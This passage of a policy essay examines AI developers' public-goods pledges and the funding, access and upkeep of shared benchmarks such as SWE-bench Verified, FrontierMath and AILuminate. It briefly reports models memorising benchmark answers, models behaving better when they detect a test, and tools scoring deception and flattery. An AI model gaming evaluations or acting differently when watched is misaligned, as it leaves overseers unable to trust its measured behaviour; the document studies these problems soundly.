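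The same agenda follows the pattern of Clark's testimony. OpenAI wants Congress to require the US government's AI centre to evaluate the most capable models and to build a field of independent assessors, and it supports common international standards. These would all be useful, and governments traditionally supply public goods. But by saying "we support", OpenAI is promising to lobby for these measures while leaving others to provide them.

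### What the California memorandum makes enforceable

OpenAI has two statements of principle on its website, but its agreement with California's attorney general mentions only the older one. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its profit-making arm as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose founding documents commit it to a public purpose. The attorney general agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI made a series of undertakings, listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

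According to the memorandum, the public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission."

Some of this is enforceable. If OpenAI took the Charter down, the attorney general could take the matter to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. Ending the agreement requires written consent from both parties. The corporation must also issue fully public reports, at least once a year, that demonstrate progress toward its mission. These are proper promises by the seven-part reading because they name a document and a reader, the reports have a deadline, and anyone can check online whether the documents are there.

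It is much less clear that the memorandum requires OpenAI to do what the Charter describes. Not For Private Gain reads the memorandum as requiring the corporation to "adopt" the Charter as the principles it will use. The attorney general could argue for that reading from the words about executing the mission, but the operative verb is "publish", and a company can publish a document that it no longer follows. A judge who accepted the stronger reading would still have to decide what "providing public goods" obliges OpenAI to provide, which the Charter does not specify. A court could easily order a company to restore a web page, but it probably would not try to order one to supply an unnamed good to society with no deadline.

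The memorandum requires OpenAI's non-profit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but it doesn't require notice of a change to the Charter. Its terms apply only to the two parties, so a university laboratory that wanted a test OpenAI had withheld would have no obvious claim under them. The attorney general's best recourse may be the final clause, which records that he relied on OpenAI's statements being true and reserves all his rights. If OpenAI plainly abandoned its principles, he could argue that it had misled him.

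The yearly report could fill part of the gap if OpenAI used it to list the public goods it had supplied, but the memorandum doesn't require such a list. In September 2026, when the first report was nearly due, Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for it, including whether OpenAI still stands by stop-and-assist. The public-goods commitment was not among them, so even the company's watchdogs seem to have stopped expecting much from it.

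### The joint promises of 2023

The commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023 contain two clauses on cooperation. In one, the companies undertook to *work toward* sharing information, with each other and with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company could work toward this for years without achieving it. In the other, the companies committed to set up or join a forum in which they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for safety. This commitment is firmer because it is clear whether a forum exists.

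On 26 July, Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) reported the creation of the Frontier Model Forum, five days after executives from two of its founders, Google and Microsoft, were photographed arriving at the White House. This is a clear case of delivery, but it proves little about the pledge's effect. Four competing companies don't agree on an organisation in five days, so they must have been planning it before they signed, and the commitment probably described something already planned.

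The FMF's founders went further than the White House text. They said that over the coming year, which ended in July 2024, the Forum would concentrate on identifying best practices, advancing safety research and helping companies and governments to share information. For research, they promised to focus initially on developing and sharing a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. Of the pledges in the table, this comes closest to a complete one, because it specifies an output, who may use it and a time period. However, it commits the Forum only to focus on a library, which it could do without ever opening one. The mandate in the FMF's later annual report doesn't mention a library and has no end date.

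Individual developers have also described what they would share. In its AI Principles of June 2018, published two months after OpenAI's Charter, Google promised to share knowledge responsibly by publishing educational materials, best practices and research. This is more concrete than "public goods", although Google could fulfil much of it by publishing very little. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish work aimed purely at making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed the field up. Meta mainly offered its models, which it released for anyone to download, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. None of these statements includes a date or a quantity. Anthropic's is arguably the most informative, because it identifies a kind of work that the company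 generally won't publish.

### The accord and the Paris Call

By the autumn of 2026, AI models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, and developers were under far more pressure to make pledges. One result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of it. The accord opens with the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and most of what follows concerns each company's own affairs: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

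In the brief cooperative part of the accord, the companies say they will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Outsiders could check whether the meetings happen if the companies announce them. The accord sets no date for a first standard and does not specify who outside the meetings could read it. It also specifies no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could examine six companies in six different ways and all report that the controls were robust.

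Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, says it creates no legal requirement or penalty and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The signatories did write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Clark had told Congress in 2018 that agreed norms could become "templates for law", so the industry has been describing its voluntary promises as a basis for legislation for at least eight years.

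The accord is public, but the administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which is confidential. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on the regulation of such models. A month later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework. While the text is confidential, outsiders cannot fill in any column of the table for it, and smaller developers cannot follow the rules even if they want to.

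The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is better drafted, at least in part. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists its signatories as nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format" and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository". The repository would be a public good, and anyone will be able to check in two years' time whether it exists.

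If the promise isn't kept, outsiders won't be able to tell who is at fault, because policy makers, researchers and developers share responsibility for it. The declaration doesn't specify who will build the repository or pay for it, which invites free-riding. The contents are optional too, since the repository "could encompass" testing protocols and benchmarking tools. Whoever holds a finding will presumably decide whether it is sensitive.

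Elsewhere, the wording gets softer the more directly it concerns the companies. Developers commit to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now allows very little independent evaluation could sign that without changing anything.

Critics objected more to the lack of enforcement than to the wording. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he objects to nothing in the statement, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, though the declaration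 remained open to them.

Signatures are a crude measure of willingness to cooperate, but they do differ between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed every joint text in the table. Google and Meta accepted the American accord, which calls for meetings, but had not accepted the French one, which calls for publication. Microsoft accepted the French accord but had not accepted the American one. These three companies' reasons may have had more to do with diplomacy than with benchmarks.

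### Is there a good reason to be vague?

Developers can defend loose wording on at least three grounds.

One reason developers word their pledges loosely is uncertainty about how AI will change. A company that had promised in 2018 to maintain a particular benchmark for ten years would now be spending money on a test that every model passes. Altman illustrates the general difficulty with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* similarly praises the 2026 accord for letting companies and government adapt as the technology changes and letting each developer pick its own auditor.

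Security also gives developers a reason to qualify their pledges. A developer that had promised to publish all its safety tests would have to release test questions about dangerous viruses or break its word. The Charter's forecast about publishing allows for this conflict.

The third is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A detailed pact in which rivals agreed to limit what they release, or when, could look like a cartel even if its purpose was safety. Lawyers who worry about this will prefer vaguer wording, such as a pledge to "share best practices".

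The arguments from uncertainty, security and antitrust law all have some merit, but none justifies a pledge that names no output. A developer that is uncertain about the future can promise for two years instead of ten and say how the promise can change. One with security concerns can list exceptions. Antitrust law is a reason for care about what rivals agree with each other, but it has little bearing on commitments a company makes alone, such as OpenAI's in its Charter or a promise to put its own tests online.

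A company cannot break a promise that names no output, which weakens the legal remedy people mention most. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish companies that fail to live up to public commitments. The agency would have to show that a company had not done what it promised. The Cato Institute asks who would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". It would be even harder to show that a company had broken a promise about "public goods" or to "work with society".

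The threat of enforcement can, however, make wording worse. Not For Private Gain compares two of OpenAI's safety frameworks. In the older, voluntary one, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations. In the newer one, written to comply with Californian and European rules, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Breaching the newer one can bring penalties under California law. A company that expects a regulator to examine its wording will write more cautiously. This is perhaps the best argument for leaving pledges voluntary, because a company can be more precise when missing a deadline would bring only embarrassment. In the texts above, though, few companies have used that freedom to be precise.

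A developer could make a pledge like this invented one and still keep all the flexibility it reasonably needs: "By 1 July 2027 we will publish two safety tests with their scoring code, free for anyone to use, and we will correct errors in them for two years. If we withhold a test for security reasons, we will say so, and a government institute will confirm that it exists. If our plans change, we will explain why on the same page." The company could still keep this pledge by publishing two poor tests, but an outsider could check whether it had kept the pledge in about ten minutes.

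## Who builds shared benchmarks, who can use them and how long they last

Two years is a long time for an AI benchmark to stay in use. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, in August 2024, and its competitors adopted it. In February 2026, OpenAI advised them to stop using it and recommended a replacement, which lasted about five months.

Benchmarks tend to go through the same steps, whoever makes them. Somebody commissions the test, experts write and check the tasks, the makers release some or all of them, and rival developers run their models on the test. Then the questions leak or the models master them, and somebody has to repair or retire the test. None of the pledges quoted so far covers these later steps.

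| Benchmark | Who paid to build it | Who can see the questions | Who has paid for checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Academics built the original, and OpenAI paid to clean it | Anyone | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of them | OpenAI and a philanthropic funder |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The AI Safety Fund, among others | Vetted safety teams, regulators and academics | No known funder |
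| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | The AI Safety Fund | Its makers, at the last report | No known funder |
| AILuminate | MLCommons and its members | Anyone for a sample, MLCommons for the official test | MLCommons |

### SWE-bench Verified

Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task is based on a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass if the model has solved the problem. A second set checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test in both sets.

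Making a hard benchmark this way takes little work, because volunteers had already written the problem reports, the fixes and the tests. But they had written them for each other, so some reports left out details that the tests required, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one independently. OpenAI kept 500 problems and released them for free.

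SWE-bench Verified did about as well as a benchmark can on the first three delivery questions. It existed, anyone could download it, and other companies reported their scores on it. OpenAI also had its own reasons to want a sound coding test, since its safety framework calls for tracking models' software engineering abilities.

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

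The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model could solve the problem and fail because it had used a different name. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that the description never mentioned. For instance, one programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the task described only one.

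The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty problems among those OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited the problems its model found hardest, where faulty ones would be expected. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score just under 84%, so at a score of 80.9% there was very little left to measure.

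Some models were also passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and the correct fix, and allowed it up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini produced wording from the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

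The examiner knew the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. Those examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, but the transcripts it published come from the clearest cases.

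OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that test too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time, software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks to be broken using this method. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

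If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score 80%, but a task can also be broken because it is too easy to pass. The engineers found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was tests that check too little and so accept an incomplete fix. Other faults lower scores, so we can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount, and two models with the same score may have passed quite different tasks.

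### What an audit is worth, and to whom

A published audit is a public good, and close to a best-shot one, because one careful audit serves everybody. The two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by experienced engineers, and OpenAI's rivals got the findings free.

OpenAI had some competitive reason to declare the benchmark invalid in the first audit, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. But the audit also found that OpenAI's own model had memorized answers, and five months later OpenAI had to admit that the test it had recommended instead was also faulty. A company interested only in its reputation would probably not have disclosed that.

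Neither audit mentions the Charter or any other pledge. OpenAI says it ran them because it uses such results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it would have had to check whether the tests worked even without a pledge. Publishing the findings went beyond its own needs, and a pledge might have influenced that decision, although nothing in the two posts suggests that one did.

Outsiders have also done some of the upkeep. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 and contributed fixes to the software it used to run the test. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, runs the 484 of the older benchmark's 500 tasks that it could get to work on its own machines. Its *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Both groups could do this work because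 the tasks were open.

### FrontierMath

In principle, FrontierMath avoids the weakness of SWE-bench. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret, so developers couldn't train on them by accident. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

When Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. Most of what is known about the arrangement comes from *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement Epoch published in January 2025 after mathematicians and researchers had complained. According to the statement, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them and could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as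 an independent check. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the funder. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch then named OpenAI in its paper but did not explain until January who owned the problems or who could see them.

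The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch accepts that it failed to do so systematically. The post that began the complaints, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that most people had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. Some contributors might have been happy to write problems for OpenAI if they had been given the choice.

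OpenAI said in its defence that it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and Epoch's staff described a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. Both statements may well be true, but the set of withheld solutions did not yet exist when OpenAI announced its record. The project's lead acknowledged that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

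Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* has since provided a rough check by giving separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and for those withheld from it. If having the solutions had helped OpenAI's models, we would expect higher scores on the first group. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the withheld problems. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the first group (about 7 of 28) and 55% of the withheld problems (about 11 of 20). Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few withheld problems the comparison would detect only a large advantage.

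In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath Tier 4 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Three months later, Tier 4 was no longer useful as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, and the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch had declared the benchmark saturated.

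OpenAI has also supported FrontierMath's upkeep. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists it as the sponsor of a data audit in 2026, without giving the amount. In March 2025, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements. Epoch also lists work for Google DeepMind in 2026 that involved testing a mathematical assistant on FrontierMath, so a direct rival has used a benchmark that OpenAI owns, though without access to its contents.

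FrontierMath is therefore a club good in which one member has privileges. Epoch had approached several potential funders, so without OpenAI the benchmark would probably have been smaller or later. OpenAI had good reason to want a hard mathematics test for its own models. That makes it the member of one of Olson's privileged groups that gains enough to pay for the good itself, and it would probably have funded the benchmark without a pledge to cooperate.

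Epoch AI's newest test largely avoids disputes over who holds the answers, because there are no known answers to leak. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 significant problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so grading doesn't depend on a human marker. The drawback is that each problem works only once, because after someone publishes a proof, later models may have been trained on it.

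### Safety tests behind a locked door

The Virology Capabilities Test covers the kind of help a laboratory worker would want from an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and support from the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the test's 322 questions use original photographs and microscope images. In results published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

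Restricting access to the questions withholds information that might help someone misuse a virus, and it protects the test from contamination. The second purpose may matter more for this test than people assume. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm but leave out explicitly hazardous material. If so, the most certain harm from publishing them would be less reliable scores.

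There is a stronger case for keeping the bacterial set secret. Nemesys Insights, the research company that built it, organised its roughly 1,000 prompts around the sequence of steps leading to a biological attack, so the full list could help someone planning one even without answers.

When the Frontier Model Forum last reported on the bacterial set, the prompts and the research papers about them were still awaiting the hazard review. The papers have since begun to appear. The third in the series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and describes a pilot in which an AI model answered the prompts and people assessed the answers. Outsiders can now study the test's design and judge whether it is sensible, but this does not give them the prompts, and the Forum has not yet reported that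 the review is over.

Biologists were arguing about what to publish long before chatbots existed, so developers did not invent this kind of restriction for their own convenience. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark that measures both how well AI agents do biological work and when they refuse it, has 107 evaluations, but the public can see only two, which form a pair. The paper justifies this by citing "accepted biosecurity research practice".

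Restricting access to a test means that few people can look for mistakes in it. Experts had checked both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, yet both were full of errors, so a virology test probably has some too. Errors can also go unnoticed in an open test. About 18 months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit of it, roughly as long as FrontierMath's errors stayed hidden. But outsiders can audit an open test without asking permission.

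Restricting access to a benchmark also makes its scores harder to interpret. Meta's Code World Model handles only text, so the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its score on the 101 virology questions that don't need an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses only text questions, but its version of the test has 107 of them, plus 172 that need images. The makers may have dropped or revised questions, which would be an improvement if they were fixing mistakes. But a reader comparing the two scores is comparing results on different sets of questions, and can't download either set to see how much the difference matters.

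Companies that didn't pay can at least use the test. Meta has used it, although it was not among the four developers that financed the AI Safety Fund. Economists would call this free-riding, but it is desirable here because an additional user costs almost nothing and the public is safer if Meta knows what its model can do.

Judging by its project titles, the fund has been more willing to pay for new tests than for maintaining old ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a second grant to SecureBio, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and one to Nemesys Insights for another benchmark and a study with human participants. None of the 11 titles mentions maintaining an existing benchmark.

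### AILuminate's compromise

MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, has tried to combine openness with secrecy. It released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a risky request, in 12 categories:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons capable of mass casualties.
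- **Non-physical hazards:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Hazards that depend on the setting:** sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

For the English version, MLCommons had people write about 24,000 prompts and divided them in half. Developers can practise on one half, and anyone can download a sample of about a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. A developer can raise its practice score by training on the practice prompts, but its official score will rise only if the improvement carries over to prompts the model hasn't seen.

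MLCommons uses a set of AI models, tuned for the task, to judge whether each answer breaks the rules. It compares the number of violations with the number from a reference system, which it based on two of the better small open models of the time. A model is rated "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violations. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" means up to three times as many, and "Poor" means more than that.

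As an invented example, suppose the reference system gives 200 bad answers to 12,000 prompts. A model with 90 would get "Very Good", one with 250 "Good" and one with 700 "Poor". A model would need 11 or fewer to get "Excellent". The scale is easy to read, but most of it is relative, so "Good" means about as safe as a pair of small models from 2024. MLCommons would have to update the reference to keep grades from rising over time.

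Technical staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms played a large part in building the benchmark, alongside academics and people from civil society groups. Their own employers' models would be graded on it, so they had an obvious interest in making it easy. The first results suggest that it wasn't, since no model earned "Excellent". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among those with "Very Good", and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "Good".

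Version 1.0 tests models with single requests, but many attempts to misuse a chatbot take several exchanges. In October 2025 MLCommons released a preliminary extension to measure how much worse models behave when the user tries a jailbreak. Even if the prompts stay secret, a model that behaves better when it detects a test would get a better grade than it deserves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

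### Do developers report the same safety tests?

A benchmark is most useful when every developer reports it. Developers all reported SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, because coding ability helps sell models and a company that left out its score would have seemed to have something to hide. Safety tests have not been adopted as widely. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in its 2024 edition that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly tested their models against different responsible-AI benchmarks. The 2025 edition still described standardised evaluations of this kind as rare among the major developers.

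OpenAI was still leading with capability scores in September 2026, when the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement gave results on three benchmarks, one in mathematics, one in abstract reasoning and one in exploiting software. A launch announcement is an advertisement, though, and developers usually put safety results in longer technical documents that fewer people read.

Those documents show some convergence on biology. The reports on Code World Model and Beam both use the Virology Capabilities Test and its companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers organisms that experts consider possible weapons. This gives outsiders results to compare, though only from two developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio found that a score of 31% on the companion test beats the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field.

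Developers have more reason to agree on tests of dangerous capabilities than on tests of bad behaviour, because they need capability tests for their safety frameworks and save money by sharing them. A behaviour test such as AILuminate produces a grade that customers can understand, so a company that expects a "Fair" will be tempted to choose another test. A joint promise to report the same few tests would remove that choice. In theory, such a promise should be easy to make, since the tests already exist, but the White House accord and the Paris Call don't name any.

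### When a safety score is really a capability score

OpenAI presents its audits of coding benchmarks as relevant to safety, with some justification. If a faulty test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Contamination makes a model look stronger than it is. But engineers also use the same coding test to decide which model to improve, and customers use it to decide which one to buy, so it would exist even if nobody cared about safety. It seems fair to count such a test as safety work only when a safety decision depends on the result.

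*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, used statistics to test whether progress on safety benchmarks merely reflects progress in general capability.

The researchers began with the scores of several dozen models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the researchers used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best captures the differences in scores. That scale accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They treated each model's position on it as its general capability and compared it with the model's score on each safety benchmark.

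For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. We would learn hardly anything from such a safety test beyond what the capability ranking already showed.

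Scores on many real safety benchmarks were correlated with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for a widely used test of ethical knowledge. Tests of social bias were much less correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because their answers were more accurate.

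The choice of score could matter as much as the subject. Two common measures assess whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, was closely correlated with capability, while the other, which measures calibration alone, was not.

The paper advised reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark and preferring tests on which a model can't do better just by being more capable. Otherwise, a developer could train a larger model, get higher "safety" scores, and take credit for safety research it never did. Blomquist and colleagues worry about this kind of safety-washing, and the correlation measures how open a benchmark is to it.

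If truthfulness improves anyway as models get bigger, a scarce research budget should go to something else, even though people benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful. A more serious objection is that correlations depend on which models one includes. Companies apply more safety training to their best models, so a correlation may partly reflect that training and not capability alone, and it could change with the next generation.

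The statistic is also of little use for judging dangerous-capability tests. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test should rise with general capability, because the test is meant to show when a more capable model has become more dangerous. A low correlation would be a reason to suspect the test. It counts as safety work because a developer adds safeguards when the score gets too high.

The approach has already produced at least one better test, MASK, which some of the same researchers released in 2025. MASK separates honesty from accuracy by first recording the answer a model gives without pressure, then pressing it to give a different one. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A developer that improves its MASK score has probably worked deliberately to do so, whereas its TruthfulQA score may rise simply because its next model is larger.

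## Published safety research, open tools and tests of one another's models

Published research is the only example of a public good that OpenAI's Charter gives, and it is the easiest of the promised outputs to count. Counting papers shows who writes about safety, but it leaves out much of what developers do for one another and for outsiders.

### Counting safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an early survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Stein-Perlman's summary on the forum LessWrong puts the number at 80, while IAPS's page puts it at 61, presumably because the list changed between versions. On either count, the three companies together published only two or three such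 papers a month. None dealt with controlling an AI model that its developer doesn't trust, or specifically with the safety of AI systems that interact with each other.

A more recent count used an AI model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. It found 2,328, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers helped write 107 of them, OpenAI's 74 and Anthropic's 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers, since some papers may have authors from more than one of them.

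Most of the growth in safety research came from papers with no link to a known safety organisation, AI company or funder. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with an available full text in 2026. A developer that cites this growth as a sign of the industry's openness is mostly taking credit for other people's work.

The totals also depend on what counts as safety. Five large AI companies and six American universities produced 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. If safety includes all work on reliability, 1,178 of those papers qualify, or one in eight.

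A count of conference papers leaves out blog posts and *system cards*, the long documents that developers publish with new models to describe their testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, for example, introduced an AI agent that probes other models for bad behaviour. Other developers could learn more from this than from many conference papers.

Counts of published research leave out work that companies keep internal. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write that companies do a significant fraction of the work on testing *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and either don't publish it or publish it after long delays. They work at Anthropic, so their description includes their own employer as well as its rivals.

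### Has publishing shrunk?

OpenAI's Charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its ordinary research. The industry as a whole now appears to be publishing less, though not always for those reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that its researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper's sources attributed these changes largely to competition.

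A six-month delay does little harm to a mathematical result, but a paper on a weakness in a current model may come out after the developer has replaced the model. Safety research often concerns particular models, so a delay can remove much of its value even if the company eventually publishes all of it.

None of the counts shows whether the companies' total output has fallen. The companies also share more than papers. Since 2025, developers have released several software tools that outsiders can use to test or police AI models. These tools are arguably closer to what economists call a public good than a paper that few people have the equipment to apply.

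### Tools that anyone can run

The table compares three tools from developers with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024.

| Tool | What the user supplies | What comes back | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Situations to try, and a model to test | Simulated conversations, scored for many kinds of bad behaviour | Anthropic until May 2026, then Meridian Labs |
| Bloom | One behaviour to look for, and a model to test | Many scenarios about that behaviour, and a measure of how often it appears | Anthropic |
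| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written content policy, and a message to check | A verdict on whether the message breaks the policy, with reasons | OpenAI |
| Inspect | Tasks, a way of running them and a scoring rule | A score and a full log | UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs |

Anthropic launched Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. The user writes a *seed instruction*, a sentence or two describing a situation, such as a company asking its AI system to hide a safety problem. One AI model, the auditor, then acts out the situation by playing the user, making up files and emails, and changing its approach if the conversation is unproductive. The model under test responds as it would to a real user. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic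 tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

Petri isn't strictly a benchmark, because the auditor improvises and no two conversations are the same. This makes it harder for a model to pass by memorizing answers, although a developer could still train on the published instructions. It also makes the scores harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues, who used a forerunner of Petri, warned that the absolute numbers were meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of instructions, and found only clear differences between models informative.

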